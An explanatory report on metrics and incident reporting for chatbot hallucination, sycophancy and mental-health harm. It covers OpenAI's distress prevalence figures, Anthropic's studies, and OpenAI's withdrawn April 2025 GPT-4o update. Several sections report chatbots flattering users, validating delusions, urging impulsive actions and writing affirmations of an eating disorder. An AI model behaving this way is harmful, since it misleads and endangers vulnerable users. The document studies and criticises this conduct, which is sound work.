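# Incident reports and public metrics for hallucination, sycophancy and user harm from AI chatbots

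## What is reported: metrics, incidents and the harms they describe

An AI chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best known. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to compose an answer piece by piece. The companies that build these models, known as developers, hold most of the evidence on how often their chatbots state falsehoods, flatter people into mistakes, or are involved in a user's crisis or death, and for the most part they choose what to publish.

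Public information about chatbot failures comes mainly from metrics and incident reports. A metric summarises many conversations or test questions in one figure, such as the number of false statements per thousand answers. An incident report describes one event, what led up to it and what may have caused it.

### Hallucination, sycophancy and user harm

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. For example, a chatbot asked who founded a town's museum might give the plausible answer that a shipping merchant founded it in 1907, when the merchant never existed and the museum opened in 1931. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such errors to both stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate its training text. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be inferred from patterns in that text.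 If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data occur there exactly once, the paper's proof implies that the pretrained model will get at least about a fifth of birthday facts wrong. More generally, a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate when the same model is used to classify statements as valid or invalid.

The second stage, post-training, is supposed to make the model useful and reliable. But most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-ten chance of being right gains a tenth of a point, on average, by guessing, so a model that answers "I don't know" when unsure will score lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses. The choice of metric is therefore part of the cause of hallucination, and readers of any published hallucination rate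 need to know how it counts "I don't know".

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put agreeing with, flattering or validating a user ahead of the truth or the user's interest. For example, a user writes that they are about to put their savings into a friend's café, which has lost money four years in a row, and the chatbot congratulates them on their loyalty. This tendency grows during post-training, when people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a second system, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will like. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well on the reward model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

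*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which RLHF increases sycophancy. For prompts in which the user holds a false belief, light training changes average agreement with that belief by approximately β × Cov(A, r), where A is an answer's agreement with the belief, r is its reward, β is the strength of the training, and the covariance is taken over the original model's answers. Sycophancy therefore rises if answers that agree earn more reward on average than answers that correct the user, which can happen when raters favour agreement. The effect nearly disappears if the original model almost always agrees or almost always corrects, because agreement then barely varies between answers.

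This version of sycophancy requires a false belief. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a bill on children and chatbots, contains a different one: validating a user's preferences or desires, with user engagement as the main purpose or effect. Lavish praise for a dull poem could count under the bill and would not count for Shapira and colleagues. Two developers could publish honest sycophancy rates that differ for no other reason. (The same analysis gives the Californian legal term "operator", which means whoever makes a chatbot available to users in the state and is often the developer.)

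User harm is physical, psychological, financial or other injury to a user, or to someone the user harms, in which a chatbot may have played a part. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists reported cases of medical and financial harm, emotional dependence and delusional thinking, among others. For example, a man who has barely slept for a week might tell a chatbot that he has overturned modern physics. The chatbot calls the work historic, night after night, and he resigns from his job to pursue it. Hallucination and sycophancy are properties of text, so anyone who has the text can look for them. Harm is harder to identify this way because the man may never mention his resignation to the chatbot, and even if he does, a reader can seldom tell from the transcript alone whether he would have resigned anyway.

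### Rates and events

Prevalence is the share of users, messages or conversations that show a given feature in a given period. It depends as much on the denominator, the total that the count is divided by, as on the count itself. For example, a chatbot might have a million users who send 20 million messages in a week, and 1,000 of those users might each send one message that suggests a plan to hurt themselves. The prevalence could then be correctly reported as 0.1% of users or 0.005% of messages.

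Nobody can read 20 million messages, so an automated system called a classifier labels conversations, for example as showing signs of suicidal intent, and the labels are counted. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layers: fast filters that screen messages as they pass, slower classifiers that re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. Rare events are hard to count accurately this way. If one conversation in a thousand is of concern, and the classifier wrongly flags one in a hundred of the others, false alarms will outnumber real cases by about ten to one. A stricter threshold removes many of the false alarms but also some of the real cases, so the published prevalence drops even if users' behaviour hasn't changed.

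Metrics can also come from test questions instead of production traffic (real conversations with users). Test results are easier to reproduce and to compare between models, but tests cover only the failures their designers anticipated.

Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody anticipated. The reporting frameworks that Sidhu and colleagues compare all cover the timeline, the system involved, the likely causes and the damage done, but they differ on what counts as an incident. The AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced public collection, accepts alleged harms and near harms, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an incident as an event that led to harm. The OECD definition therefore excludes near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, such as when a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and a pharmacist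 catches it. How to count repeated events is also unsettled. A faulty update that reaches every user on the same day could count as one incident or several million.

Metrics and incident reports cannot replace each other. Suppose a developer halves the share of bad replies in conversations about self-harm, and in the same month adds a memory feature that carries a user's delusion from one conversation into the next. Some people are harmed in a way the classifier has no label for, while the metric keeps improving. A careful report on a single death among them could show how the harm happened, but not whether it happened to thirty people or thirty thousand.

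In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue that a raw count of incidents mixes together people's willingness to report, the amount of use, and the harm per use. For their case study, they estimated how often chatbots responded badly when US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, either by encouraging those thoughts or by failing to discourage them. They estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2024, 2.4 million of them with bad replies, and 12 million in 2025, 4 million of them with bad replies. The share of conversations with bad replies fell from 60% to a third, even though their number rose by two-thirds.

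These numbers are rough. They rest on OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and on OpenAI's grading of its own models' replies. Mengesha and colleagues had to extrapolate both to every other company's chatbot. They give a probability of only 59% to the conclusion that use grew while harm per use fell.

Searches of the incident databases for the same problem found only a handful of people. After removing duplicates and composite stories, Mengesha and colleagues found one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025 in the OECD's collection. In the AI Incident Database, the tally of harms rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025 because two of the entries for 2025 were not single events. One was an assessment of harmful chatbot personas, and the other was a metric, OpenAI's statement about how many of its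 users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

### Who holds the data

Developers have the logs, the classifiers' labels, users' complaints and internal test results. Outsiders can put test questions to a chatbot, but otherwise they depend on press reports, complaints that reach them directly, court filings (which contain allegations until a court has ruled on them) and whatever a developer releases. Georgetown Law's list of open questions for developers includes how many complaints about sycophancy a company has received, whether it told the users who were exposed to dangerous replies, and whether it responds to incidents within hours or weeks.

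Disclosure is not clearly improving either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The use and impact of models after release were among the most opaque topics. Some of the drop may be due to revised criteria and the inclusion of new companies, but several companies had also stopped disclosing information they once disclosed. Mengesha and colleagues note that, as of May 2026, there was no figure for Gemini comparable to OpenAI's 0.15%.

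*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) shows what outsiders can learn without logs. The Human Line Project, a support group, had used a form on its website to invite reports of mental-health harm linked to chatbots. The researchers kept 185 of the 237 responses, 95 from the affected people themselves and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians who coded the accounts found clear descriptions of delusions in 102, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the belief. More than half of all the reports mentioned social isolation, and about a sixth mentioned a lost job. Four reports, all second-hand, described a death by suicide.

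Morrin and colleagues call this preliminary signal detection and say that it can't establish prevalence or causation. The people chose to come forward, nobody verified their accounts, and raters agreed only moderately on whether delusions were present. The answers also varied with who was reporting. Loss of insight, meaning that the person no longer recognised the beliefs as doubtful, was 38 percentage points more common in second-hand accounts, as one might expect, since people who lose insight are often unaware of it. Among the 86 reports that dated the onset of harm, most pointed to the second and third quarters of 2025. That may reflect changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT that April, or more people using chatbots. A developer that knows how many people use its chatbot could begin to separate the two explanations, but a support group doesn't have that figure.

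Logs also miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents. Those incidents were service failures, and injuries are presumably even harder to detect from a server. Some harms can be reported only by the person affected or someone close to them.

### Seven design choices and three questions

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines how nine American industries, including nuclear power, healthcare and pesticides, collect incident reports. It identifies seven choices that anyone designing such a system faces.

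| Design choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable for them |
| Who submits and who receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, government bodies |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the risk has gone | Hazard (a dangerous capability), situation (that capability exposed to the world), near miss, harm |
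| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What follows a report | Sharing with trusted parties, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action |

Proposals for AI incident reporting have often left out these choices. Of 30 articles that Wei and Heim reviewed, three covered all seven, and 13 did not specify who would submit the reports, who would receive them, or both.

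A reporting system's goal constrains its other design choices. Learning from incidents conflicts with holding companies accountable for them, because a company that expects a fine will not volunteer its mistakes. Wei and Heim found few systems that do both, and they suggest separate systems for separate goals. The other choices, for metrics as well as incidents, are what to count, who reports to whom, and who checks what is reported.

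Wei and Heim favour counting near misses because they are much more common than injuries. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also want precise reporting thresholds, because companies exploit vague ones or ones with loopholes. Some American states used to exempt thefts of encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies did not disclose these thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13%.

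Mandatory reporting rules usually apply to companies and cover severe harm, so hazards, near misses and most users' experiences are left to voluntary channels. The most admired of these is aviation's confidential reporting system, though Wei and Heim doubt that it would transfer to AI, where competition is fierce and harms cross many industries. Reports from users are a particular gap. A European poll found that consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and a government agency 10%. If chatbot users behave the same way, most complaints will go to the company that runs the chatbot, but not every developer has a channel for reports of harm, and existing forms do not always record what the harm was. Fear of liability also discourages reporting. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the courts could not obtain their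 reports.

Wei and Heim draw mainly on American practice and do not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits, so their work is more a guide to building a reporting system than a case for having one. It also covers events rather than metrics. Its discussion of audits, in which the company or an outside body verifies a report and looks for causes, comes closest to addressing who checks what is reported. An independent audit of a metric would instead require an outside body with no stake in the result to draw a sample of conversations, label them by hand, and compare its labels with the classifier's.

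## OpenAI's estimates of users in mental distress, October 2025

The 0.15% figure that Mengesha and colleagues relied on comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post published on 27 October. In it, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (abnormally high mood and energy), of suicidal planning or intent, or of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company had been able to mitigate "the serious mental health issues". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says more than a million people a week* (2025) reported his remark alongside the new estimates.

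OpenAI's post gives only percentages. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the percentages of users into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs* converted the percentages of messages into numbers of messages, based on about 18 billion a week.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages | Messages per week |
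|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent (users); suicidal thoughts or intent (messages) | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 9 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

Gizmodo added up the users and got nearly three million. The real total would be lower because, as OpenAI notes in a footnote, some users show more than one kind of sign. The published percentages are also rounded, so 0.01% could mean anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, or 0.9 to 2.7 million messages.

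The two suicide figures also have different definitions. The user figure covers only people who show explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. A hint at not wanting to be here any more could count towards the second figure but not the first, so dividing nine million messages by 1.2 million people does not give the number of messages per person in crisis. The definitions for emotional attachment match, and dividing those figures gives four or five flagged messages per flagged user, out of the 22 or so messages an average user sends in a week. OpenAI's assessment of a person's state can therefore be based on very little text.

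### Definitions, classifiers and clinicians

OpenAI first writes guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and the replies it does and doesn't want from the model. The guide on emotional reliance, for example, separates healthy use from exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The guide on mental health covers psychosis, mania and milder signals such as an isolated delusion. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions. An automated system then flags conversations that appear to fit them, and OpenAI bases its prevalence figures on these flags.

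The post does not include the guides, the number of conversations OpenAI analysed, or the error rates of the system that flagged them, so an outsider could not repeat the measurement even with access to the logs.

OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, and more than 170 of them helped by writing ideal replies, analysing and rating the model's replies, or giving general advice. Their published ratings cover only ChatGPT's replies. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. OpenAI calls this fair reliability.

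There is no such agreement figure for whether the user was in distress, the question behind the prevalence estimates. That question may be at least as hard to answer. In Morrin and colleagues' study of support-group reports, raters agreed only moderately on whether an account described delusions, even though the accounts, unlike most ChatGPT chats, were about the person's mental health.

### The arithmetic of rare events

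Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week, and 0.1% of them, or 1,000 people, are in distress. A classifier that catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would be right about 99.9% of users. But it would flag 900 people who are in distress and 999 who are not, so fewer than half of the flagged users would be in distress. The developer would report a prevalence of 0.19%, almost double the true rate.

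The published figure is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. The table keeps the number of people in distress at 1,000 and the share of them detected at 90%.

| Share of other users wrongly flagged | False alarms | Published prevalence | Share of flagged users who are real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.10% | 90% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 0.14% | 64% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.19% | 47% |
| 0.2% | 1,998 | 0.29% | 31% |

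In the top row, the published figure happens to be correct because the classifier misses 100 people and wrongly flags 100 others. The published prevalence nearly triples from the top row to the bottom, even though users' mental states are the same in both.

This makes trends hard to interpret. In the third row, the published figure would drop from 0.19% to about 0.145% if the number of people in distress fell by half. It would drop to 0.14% if distress stayed the same but engineers halved the false-alarm rate. A reader who sees only the published figures could not tell whether distress had fallen or detection had improved.

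If a classifier catches a share *s* of real cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else, the true prevalence is (published figure − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*). The error rates in the following examples are invented for illustration. OpenAI's 0.15% would mean about 1.3 million people in suicidal crisis if the classifier caught 90% of cases and raised no false alarms. If it still caught 90% but wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, the total would be about 445,000. If it missed half of the cases and raised no false alarms, the total would be 2.4 million. OpenAI did not give its classifier's error rates in the post or say whether it had corrected the estimates for them.

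OpenAI acknowledges that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can significantly affect the reported numbers. A footnote compares the task to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It adds that catching a useful share of the real cases means tolerating some false positives. This is sensible for a safety system, since showing someone a hotline number they don't need does little harm, while missing a crisis can lead to a death. But if the prevalence estimate uses flags from a system tuned for safety, the flags will tend to outnumber the real cases.

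User-level figures may also count some people as distressed simply because they use ChatGPT a lot. If a classifier reads messages one at a time and wrongly flags one in 20,000, a person who sends 22 messages a week has about a 0.11% chance of at least one false flag, which is nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's 0.15% estimate. For someone who sends 200 messages, the chance is about 1%.

Missed cases are harder to count than false alarms, because finding them means searching the conversations that nobody flagged. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of a mental-health chatbot called Ash, clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations. The audit used the "rule of three", under which a sample of *n* conversations with no missed cases implies, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 3/*n*. For 600 conversations, that limit is 0.5%, more than three times the 0.15% that OpenAI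 reported for suicidal planning. To lower the limit to 0.01%, clinicians would have to read 30,000 conversations and find no missed cases, which would be expensive but possible for a company of OpenAI's size.

### How much the new model improved

The post is as much about a model update as about prevalence. On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5, the default model in ChatGPT. According to the post's subtitle, the update reduced replies that "fall short of our desired behavior" by 65% to 80%. This claim rests on three kinds of evidence with different baselines.

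| Area | Fall in undesired replies in production traffic, against GPT-5 of August | Fall on hard conversations rated by clinicians, against GPT-4o | Score on OpenAI's automated test, August and October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

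The production figures are the closest to what users experience, but they are reductions from a baseline that OpenAI did not publish. A 65% cut could take the share of undesired replies from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The difference between 7% and 0.35% is large when the suicide category alone includes 1.2 million people a week.

The automated test scores look the most dramatic but are the weakest evidence. OpenAI explains in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, that a language model grades the answers and that the company built the tests around cases its existing models were handling badly. A test built from one model's failures exaggerates the next model's improvement. Suppose two models each fail on a tenth of all conversations, but on different ones. On a test consisting only of the first model's failures, the first scores zero and the second 100%,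 even though they fail equally often overall. OpenAI states in both documents that error rates on these tests do not represent average production traffic.

The clinicians' ratings are less vulnerable to this because people did the grading, though OpenAI again chose the conversations for their difficulty. The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, and found a smaller improvement than OpenAI's production figures suggest. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had reported in August that GPT-5 gave more than 25% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A 25% cut followed by a 65% cut would be a total reduction of 74%, while the clinicians found a 39% reduction for psychosis and mania. The two results don't contradict each other, because the conversations and graders were different, but it would be misleading to combine these percentages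 or quote the largest as the size of the improvement.

MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which reproduces New York Times reporting, reports on an MIT lab that had earlier studied heavy ChatGPT users with OpenAI. The lab found the new model significantly better in simulated mental health crises. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, an extract from the same reporting, adds that experts agree GPT-5 is safer. Given this outside support, it seems reasonable to accept that the update helped, but the size of the effect is unknown.

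### A snapshot on OpenAI's terms

A week after the post appeared, three former federal consumer-protection officials published a response through Georgetown Law (2025). They objected that OpenAI had not explained why it chose these categories and left out others, such as substance abuse, or what standards it based its definitions on. They also could not tell how independent the clinicians were, or whether their advice could prevail when it conflicted with making money. Their broadest complaint was that "intermittent blog posts that offer single snapshots based on self-selected metrics" are no substitute for consistent criteria and measurements over time, which would let the public see whether harm was declining.

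OpenAI had more or less conceded the last point in advance. It called the prevalence figures its best current estimates, said they might change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour changed, and warned that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones. It promised to keep measuring but set no date for publishing the results. The warning was honest, and some revision is unavoidable when a method is this new. But a developer can keep its figures comparable by running the old and new classifiers on the same month of conversations and publishing both results, which OpenAI did not commit to doing.

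Steven Adler, who led safety work at OpenAI until late 2024, warned more generally that AI companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". Raicu quotes this warning in *About Chatbot Psychosis* and notes that the subtitle of OpenAI's post claimed success. Adler argued for scepticism in the New York Times the day after the post came out.

OpenAI's choice of what to publish was not simply self-serving here, because the figure would predictably lead to the headline "More than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide." Adler's point applies better to OpenAI's later choice of whether to publish the figure again.

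### Whether ChatGPT caused the distress

These prevalence figures describe the state users appear to be in. They don't measure whether ChatGPT helped those users, harmed them or had no effect.

Mental distress is common whether or not people use chatbots. Platformer cites the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American advocacy group, for the estimates that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year and that 12.6% of those aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Any product with 800 million weekly users will therefore have many people in crisis among them, though this doesn't rule out ChatGPT as a cause. The two sets of figures can't show whether distress is more or less common among ChatGPT's users than among other people, because the American figures cover a year and include thoughts that people may have told nobody about, while OpenAI's cover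 a week and include only what people typed.

Finding a cause would require following the same users over several months, or comparing people whom OpenAI had randomly given either a more agreeable or a less agreeable version of the model. OpenAI is in a far better position to run such studies than anyone else.

The figure for emotional attachment is a partial exception, because ChatGPT is necessarily part of the cause of users' attachment to it. It is still unclear whether this attachment does harm, for instance by displacing friends and family, or is mostly a comfort to people who had little company to begin with.

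Clinical studies have begun to examine the question using patients instead of chat logs. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports on a study at one large medical centre, where 61% of the cases that involved chatbots were people in their first episode of psychosis. This is some evidence against the idea that chatbots reinforce delusions only in people with a long history of illness. It cannot show that the chatbot started the illness, because every psychotic disorder has a first episode, whether or not a chatbot is involved, and people who are already becoming ill may well spend long hours talking to one.

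Many more people may also be at risk than show signs of an emergency. According to Slashdot's extract, mental health professionals told the New York Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because people prone to delusional thinking, who studies suggest could make up 5% to 15% of the population, were among the most vulnerable to a chatbot's constant validation. OpenAI's 0.07% would leave out someone who had never sounded psychotic or manic, but whose odd but manageable belief had hardened over months of conversation with a chatbot that agreed with them.

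### Figures published since

Platformer hoped for updated data within six months to a year, but OpenAI's next posts on the subject had none. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million and announces new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. If 0.15% of users still showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, that would be 1.35 million people a week out of 900 million, but the post does not repeat or revise the percentage. Most of the post concerns lawsuits over users' mental health, which a Californian court had just combined into a single proceeding.

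OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a system that writes short notes about earlier warning signs for the model to use in later conversations. In the company's tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the scores before or after. If the 50% is a relative increase, the share of safe responses was at most two-thirds beforehand, yet in October 2025 OpenAI had reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations. The new tests were presumably harder, so these two figures can't be treated as a series either.

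OpenAI's system cards are the closest thing it has to a regular series of measurements. In October it said that emotional reliance and mental health emergencies would join the standard tests for future models, and in the GPT-5.1 card the following month, OpenAI (2025) confirmed that it had added them. These scores can show whether one model does better than the last only if the questions stay the same, which OpenAI does not promise. A test on which the model already scores 97% leaves little room to measure improvement, so OpenAI will eventually have to replace it. The scores also rate the model's replies, so they don't measure how many users are in distress.

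In July 2026, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reported that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. OpenAI's first report on teenage use followed that October. According to the Reuters account in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), the report found that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. In nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user took one or left within five minutes. The Reuters account gives no figure for distress or emotional reliance. An average of 15 minutes is also compatible with a small group of very heavy users, who are the main concern.

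On the same day, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, published a test of ChatGPT's version for teenagers. It used more than a dozen test accounts and found that alerts to parents about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that much of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were fully active, which can take hours. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked long enough and still produced no timely alert. The test used too few accounts to establish a failure rate, but OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how quickly alerts reach parents in actual use.

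Anthropic has published the most informative work outside OpenAI. Its December 2025 post on users' wellbeing described a classifier that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in conversations with Claude and shows a banner with sources of help. The company must know how often the banner appears, a count close to the crisis referrals that one of California's chatbot laws covers, but it published only test scores. Those scores depended heavily on the test. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk, 86% of longer simulated conversations, and 91% of real conversations that an older model had begun and sometimes mishandled.

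*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations with a tool that summarises chats without showing them to researchers. About one conversation in 300 (0.33%) showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential for "reality distortion", meaning that the exchange could leave the user with false beliefs about the world. These figures cannot be compared with OpenAI's to tell which company's users are in more trouble. The 0.33% rate is higher than any of OpenAI's, but it is a share of conversations, not of users or messages, and vulnerability is a wider category than psychosis or suicidal intent.

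The study comes closer than OpenAI's to addressing cause, because it rates the whole exchange and not just the user's state. In some conversations Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution, and some users then acted on conspiracy theories it had validated. Others sent messages Claude had drafted for them and came back to say they regretted it. Still, the main figures measure potential for harm. The researchers could see only single conversations, and seldom what the person did next.

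Two other Anthropic studies of real conversations examined related questions. One from June 2025 classed 2.9% of conversations with Claude as emotional in nature. Users tended to sound more positive by the end of these conversations, but this is little evidence of how they felt the next day. The other study sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and examined those in which people wanted personal guidance. Willison (2026) quotes its main result, that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these guidance conversations. That rate measures the model's behaviour rather than users' mental health.

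Less data is available for other companies. Mengesha and colleagues noted that there was still no comparable figure for Google's Gemini in May 2026. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported that Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, announced in the week of OpenAI's post that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. Prevalence figures from before and after a change like that would not be comparable, since removing an age group alters the prevalence of distress in the remaining user base.

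Sharma and colleagues also report the only trend over time in this material, based on conversations that users submitted with feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions appeared to rise, particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released its Claude 4 models. The researchers do not attribute the rise to the models, because the kind of person who chooses to send feedback may have changed over the year, or users may have come to trust AI with more personal matters. In the same data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm.

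## The withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the measurement of sycophancy

OpenAI learned in April 2025 that users' approval can be a poor guide to a model's quality. It released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI then published two posts about the episode, which together amount to a voluntary incident report.

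### Release and withdrawal

The second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the dates. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It didn't announce the change because it expected it to be subtle. Over the weekend the company monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the sycophancy quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

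Some complaints were about absurd praise. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, objected that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a more worrying example from Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating an eating disorder for a user who was pretending to have one. OpenAI acknowledges that, beyond flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

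### The causes OpenAI gave

In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it said the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback and memory and fresher training data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

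An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.8. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.77 to 0.62. If each signal has half the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards flattery. The two answers score the same when the primary signal has 60% of the weight, so a series of small reductions in its weight could have no visible effect until one takes it below 60%.

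### What the tests measured

Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests focused on malicious users, with some coverage of high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It also tested for hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress rather than to block a launch. Experienced staff spent time talking to each new model, in what the company called "vibe checks". Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

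No test in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not made their work part of the process. Some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off and others worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the strength of good test results despite a few people's unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

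The A/B test was badly suited to catching sycophancy. Thumbs-up ratings had probably helped make the model more agreeable, and OpenAI then used the same kind of rating as evidence that the model was good.

### The posts as an incident report

The software developer Willison (2025) called the first post "relatively thin", but likened the second to "a good outage postmortem", the kind of report that engineers write after a service fails. The comparison is fair for the post's account of causes. Few companies disclose that their own testers had doubts before a launch, and this is the most useful detail in either post because it points to a decision that other developers could make differently.

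By the standards of the reporting frameworks that Sidhu and colleagues compared, OpenAI covered the timeline, the system and the likely causes but not the harm. The first post mentions that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, but neither post gives the number of people who received the update or complained, or any measure of how much more sycophantic the model became. Neither describes a specific case of harm. OpenAI wrote only that such behaviour "can raise safety concerns", including about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

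OpenAI could have used its own records to count the people who received the update. Finding out who had been harmed would have been much harder, but the company could have reported whether it had tried. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the posts, notes that there were stories of ChatGPT reinforcing people's delusions before the update and that the update made things much worse. It also asks how often ChatGPT does this. If the earlier version also did it, restoring that version would have reduced the harm but not eliminated it, even though the incident was over.

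In the second post, OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations, and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. A later release shows how much judgement this leaves to the company. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August 2026, reports that the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 on simulated conversations about self-harm, down from 0.967 for the model it replaced. OpenAI called the drop statistically significant but released the model, noting that undesired replies had not increased in online experiments. This decision was better founded than the one in 2025, because the experiments measured bad replies and not just user satisfaction. But OpenAI again had a test that looked bad and an online experiment that looked good, and outsiders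 could see only the test figures.

### Scripted tests and production rates

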